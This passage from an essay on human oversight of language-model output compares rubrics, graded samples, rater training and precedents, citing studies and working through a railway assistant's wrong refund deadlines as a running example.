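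The graders used the same rubric that some of the students had received, which may have favoured the rubric group. Lipnevich and colleagues doubt this, because students given both the rubric and the samples did no better than those given samples alone. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, since most students given both said they had relied mainly on the excellent sample. These students also thought the sample had helped them more than the rubric, so their preferences were again a poor guide to what helped.

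Students given only the rubric described going through their drafts "line by line, point by point", much as an overseer does. Students given samples mostly imitated the excellent one and ignored the other two. One asked why he should waste time on weak essays. That makes sense for a writer, but an overseer is looking for faults and so has more use for the weak sample.

Other research on samples is inconclusive. *A systematic review of the educational uses and effects of exemplars* (To, Panadero and Carless, 2022) covers 40 studies, many of which measured students only after the teaching. Teachers also often combined samples with rubrics or practice at assessing work, which makes the effect of the samples hard to isolate.

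### Training raters to share a standard

Employers have a similar problem when managers rate their staff. One solution is frame-of-reference training, which combines rules, examples and practice. Raters learn what each aspect of performance means and study samples of good and bad work. They then rate practice cases, compare their ratings with experts' and discuss the differences.

Researchers usually measure raters' accuracy by how closely their ratings match those of experts. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) cites a 1994 meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt, which found that the training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations. A 2012 update with more than four times as many studies found an improvement of 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a typical trained rater would be more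 accurate than about 80% of untrained raters on the first estimate and 69% on the second.

The update, *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), also found that some measures of accuracy improved more than others. One of the most improved was Borman's differential accuracy, which measures how closely a rater's scores for different people rise and fall with the experts' scores. Being equally generous to everyone doesn't lower a rater's result on this measure, so the gain looks more like better sensitivity than a change in response bias.

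Another method, rater error training, warns people about common biases such as leniency. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report that it reduces those biases but can make ratings less accurate. A rater warned about leniency may lower every mark, including those that were already accurate.

In an experiment with 85 students, those who learned about biases did better on a test about biases. But the group that received all the types of training together came closest to the experts' ratings of an employee's tasks. That group also covered more material than the others, which may explain part of its advantage.

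Raters may need more than written standards. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of people who rate search dogs, found that a list describing each level of performance wasn't enough for at least some raters. It suggests that these raters might benefit from seeing and discussing examples.

McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, tested the parts of frame-of-reference training separately. Repeated rating practice made raters more accurate, and feedback on the practice increased the gain. The teaching content made raters agree more with one another, but it didn't make them more accurate than a control group. This is another reason for the railway to plant errors in the practice answers it gives reviewers, whether the reviewers also get a guide or samples.

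### Raters who agree and are wrong

Raters can agree more without becoming more accurate if they share a blind spot. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each flags an answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

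Suppose 12 of the 20 errors in the assistant's 100 answers are wrong claim deadlines. Two reviewers using the guide that requires only that an answer include a deadline both catch the other eight errors, miss all 12 wrong deadlines and raise no false alarms. Two others work without a guide. Each has a 70% chance of catching any given error and a 10% chance of flagging any given right answer, and their mistakes are independent.

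| | Two reviewers with the guide | Two reviewers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors each catches, out of 20 | 8 | 14 on average |
| False alarms each raises, out of 80 | 0 | 8 on average |
| Agreement | 100% | 77% |
| Kappa | 1 | 0.34 |
| Errors at least one catches | 8 | about 18 |
| Right answers at least one flags | 0 | about 15 |

A company that judged its reviewers by kappa would choose the first pair, who miss more than half of the errors. Together, the second pair catch nearly all the errors, but they also raise about 15 false alarms.

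Agreement is still worth measuring, because low agreement may mean that the instructions are unclear. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026) set out to measure agreement among experts who reviewed a language model's summaries of hospital discharge letters.

### Past decisions or written policy

Content moderators often face questions whose only answer is what their community accepts. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested whether past decisions or written rules better help people match a community's judgement. In the study, 35 people from three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and another 60 people rated how toxic social media posts were on a scale from 1 to 5.

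With written rules, people ticked the guidelines that applied and gave a decision. With precedents, they saw the 15 most similar past cases and marked those that should count as precedents for the new case. The precedents were binding, because software then adopted the most common decision among the marked cases and broke any tie in favour of the most similar one. The same people also gave their own decision after looking at the cases, which shows the effect of using precedents only as examples.

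The table shows how many percentage points more accurate people were with past cases than with written rules.

| Group | Binding precedents | Cases as examples only |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: people who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | +16.7 | No clear difference |
| Toxicity: people who had been targets | +19.1 | No clear difference |
| Reddit: Coronavirus | +23.3 | No clear difference |
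| Reddit: Games | +16.0 | No clear difference |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (could be chance) | +20.0 |

In four of the five groups, similar cases clearly helped only when people couldn't overrule the precedents they had chosen. People seem to have been good at recognising relevant cases but less good at following them. Mozannar's trainees had a similar difficulty with the lessons they had written themselves. The fifth group shows the opposite pattern, and Chen and Zhang speculate that this community's tolerance of ambiguous posts may have contributed.

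Some of these results rest on little data. The Coronavirus figure, the largest in the table, comes from a single set of ten comments. The toxicity task may also have favoured precedents, because each past post has a rating, whereas a list of warning signs doesn't show whether a post deserves a 3 or a 4.

Accuracy here meant matching the moderators' actual decisions or the group's average rating. That is a sensible way to measure what a community accepts, but it is close to measuring agreement, and it wouldn't work for the refund deadline. If the railway's reviewers had approved 28-day deadlines in the past, binding precedents would lead them to approve the next one too. For questions of fact, the written terms seem a better guide than precedents, which seem better suited to questions such as whether an answer is rude.

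### Examples that narrow what people produce

Companies also ask people to write test questions for a model, and examples can limit what they think of. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 collections of questions that paid workers had written to test language models, after reading instructions that included sample questions. On average, about 73% of a collection's samples followed the same simple wording pattern, as did about 61% of the questions workers then wrote.

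This could just mean that the pattern suits the task. To check, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without samples in the instructions.

| Task | Pattern in the samples | Share of questions using it, without samples | With samples | Different patterns, without samples | With samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long events last | "How long" | 38% | 68% | 10 | 4 |
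| Who or what a word refers to | "What is the name" | 8% | 32% | 9 | 5 |

Only ten people took part, but the effect was large on both tasks. It resembles learners' tendency to follow an example instead of the instructions beside it, except that here the samples were good and the harm came from what people stopped thinking of.

If the railway asks staff to find new weaknesses in its assistant and shows them the 40-minute refund failure, they may well write dozens of questions about refunds and none about bicycles or wheelchairs. Adding more samples may not fix this. In five of the 14 collections, workers used the pattern even more often than it appeared in the samples, and those five had relatively many samples. Parmar and colleagues recommend more varied samples and suggest ways to provide them, such as giving each worker a different random selection. The railway could also ask for questions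 first and show the known failures afterwards.

Parmar and colleagues studied people who write questions, so their results may not apply to people who check answers.

### People reviewing language-model output

Recent studies of people reviewing text or code from language models mostly use rules. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used software that listens to patient visits and drafts the notes, and they reviewed 356 drafts. Their review form covered accidental inclusions, omissions, invented content and bias. In the protocol for another study, *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, physicians sort errors in discharge documents into seven categories.

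Such forms produce a count of the errors that physicians notice, but not a detection rate, because nobody counts the errors they overlook. Researchers also can't tell from the count whether the form helps unless another group reviews the same documents with no form, or with samples of faulty notes.

*RubricBench* (2026) does report how often human reviewers were right. Two people with experience of evaluating language models chose the better answer in each of 100 pairs. They were right 92.0% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61.0% with rubrics written by Google's Gemini model, where guessing would have scored 50%. A poor rubric can therefore be nearly useless, even to experienced reviewers. But nobody judged the pairs without a rubric, so the poor rubrics may have misled the reviewers or merely failed to help them. Choosing between two answers is also easier in one way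 than ordinary oversight, where a reviewer usually has no second answer for comparison.

None of these studies compares rules with examples, so the evidence for using either to review language-model output is indirect. The students' revisions favour rubrics and the moderation experiment favours binding precedents, but neither study measured whether people caught a model's errors.

Two features of a scoring guide probably matter whether examples or rules turn out to help more. One is an instruction for cases where the reviewer can't tell if an answer passes. *AIRA* (2026), a checklist for code written by AI, lets reviewers mark an item as a pass, a fail or unknown. An unknown on a critical item should count as a provisional fail until someone has tested the code. With this option, the railway's reviewer could mark the 28-day deadline as unknown and look it up, instead of giving the point because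 the answer mentions a deadline.

The other feature is length. A company that adds an item after each new failure will end up with a long list, and *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) suggests that this can make judgments worse. The study used AI judges, not people, to decide whether texts were faithful to their sources. The judges had either no checklist or a general one with three, six or ten items. The $d'$ values below are calculated from the published rates.

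| Test set and method | Faulty texts caught | Good texts rejected | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEdits: no checklist | 76.0% | 8.9% | 2.1 |
| SummEdits: 3 items | 77.4% | 13.7% | 1.8 |
| SummEdits: 6 items | 80.8% | 20.5% | 1.7 |
| SummEdits: 10 items | 83.6% | 23.3% | 1.7 |
| RAGTruth: no checklist | 88.1% | 19.4% | 2.0 |
| RAGTruth: 3 items | 92.5% | 22.5% | 2.2 |
| RAGTruth: 6 items | 96.2% | 44.4% | 1.9 |
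| RAGTruth: 10 items | 95.0% | 58.8% | 1.4 |

With a ten-item checklist, the judges caught more faulty texts than with none, but they also rejected far more good ones, and their sensitivity fell on both sets.

Human reviewers might use a checklist more sensibly, but their errors on individual items would still accumulate. If an answer must pass all ten items, and each item has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a good answer, the checklist will reject about 40% of good answers ($1 - 0.95^{10}$).

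On the RAGTruth set, some false alarms arose because the checks forbade even light synthesis of several passages, which the human annotators had accepted. A graded sample showing an acceptable answer that combined two passages could help reviewers understand what the rule against unsupported claims was meant to exclude. There is a little evidence that combining rules with examples helps AI graders. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (2025), a model marked mathematical proofs using five similar graded examples, and adding a rubric made its marks significantly more accurate on two of the four questions.
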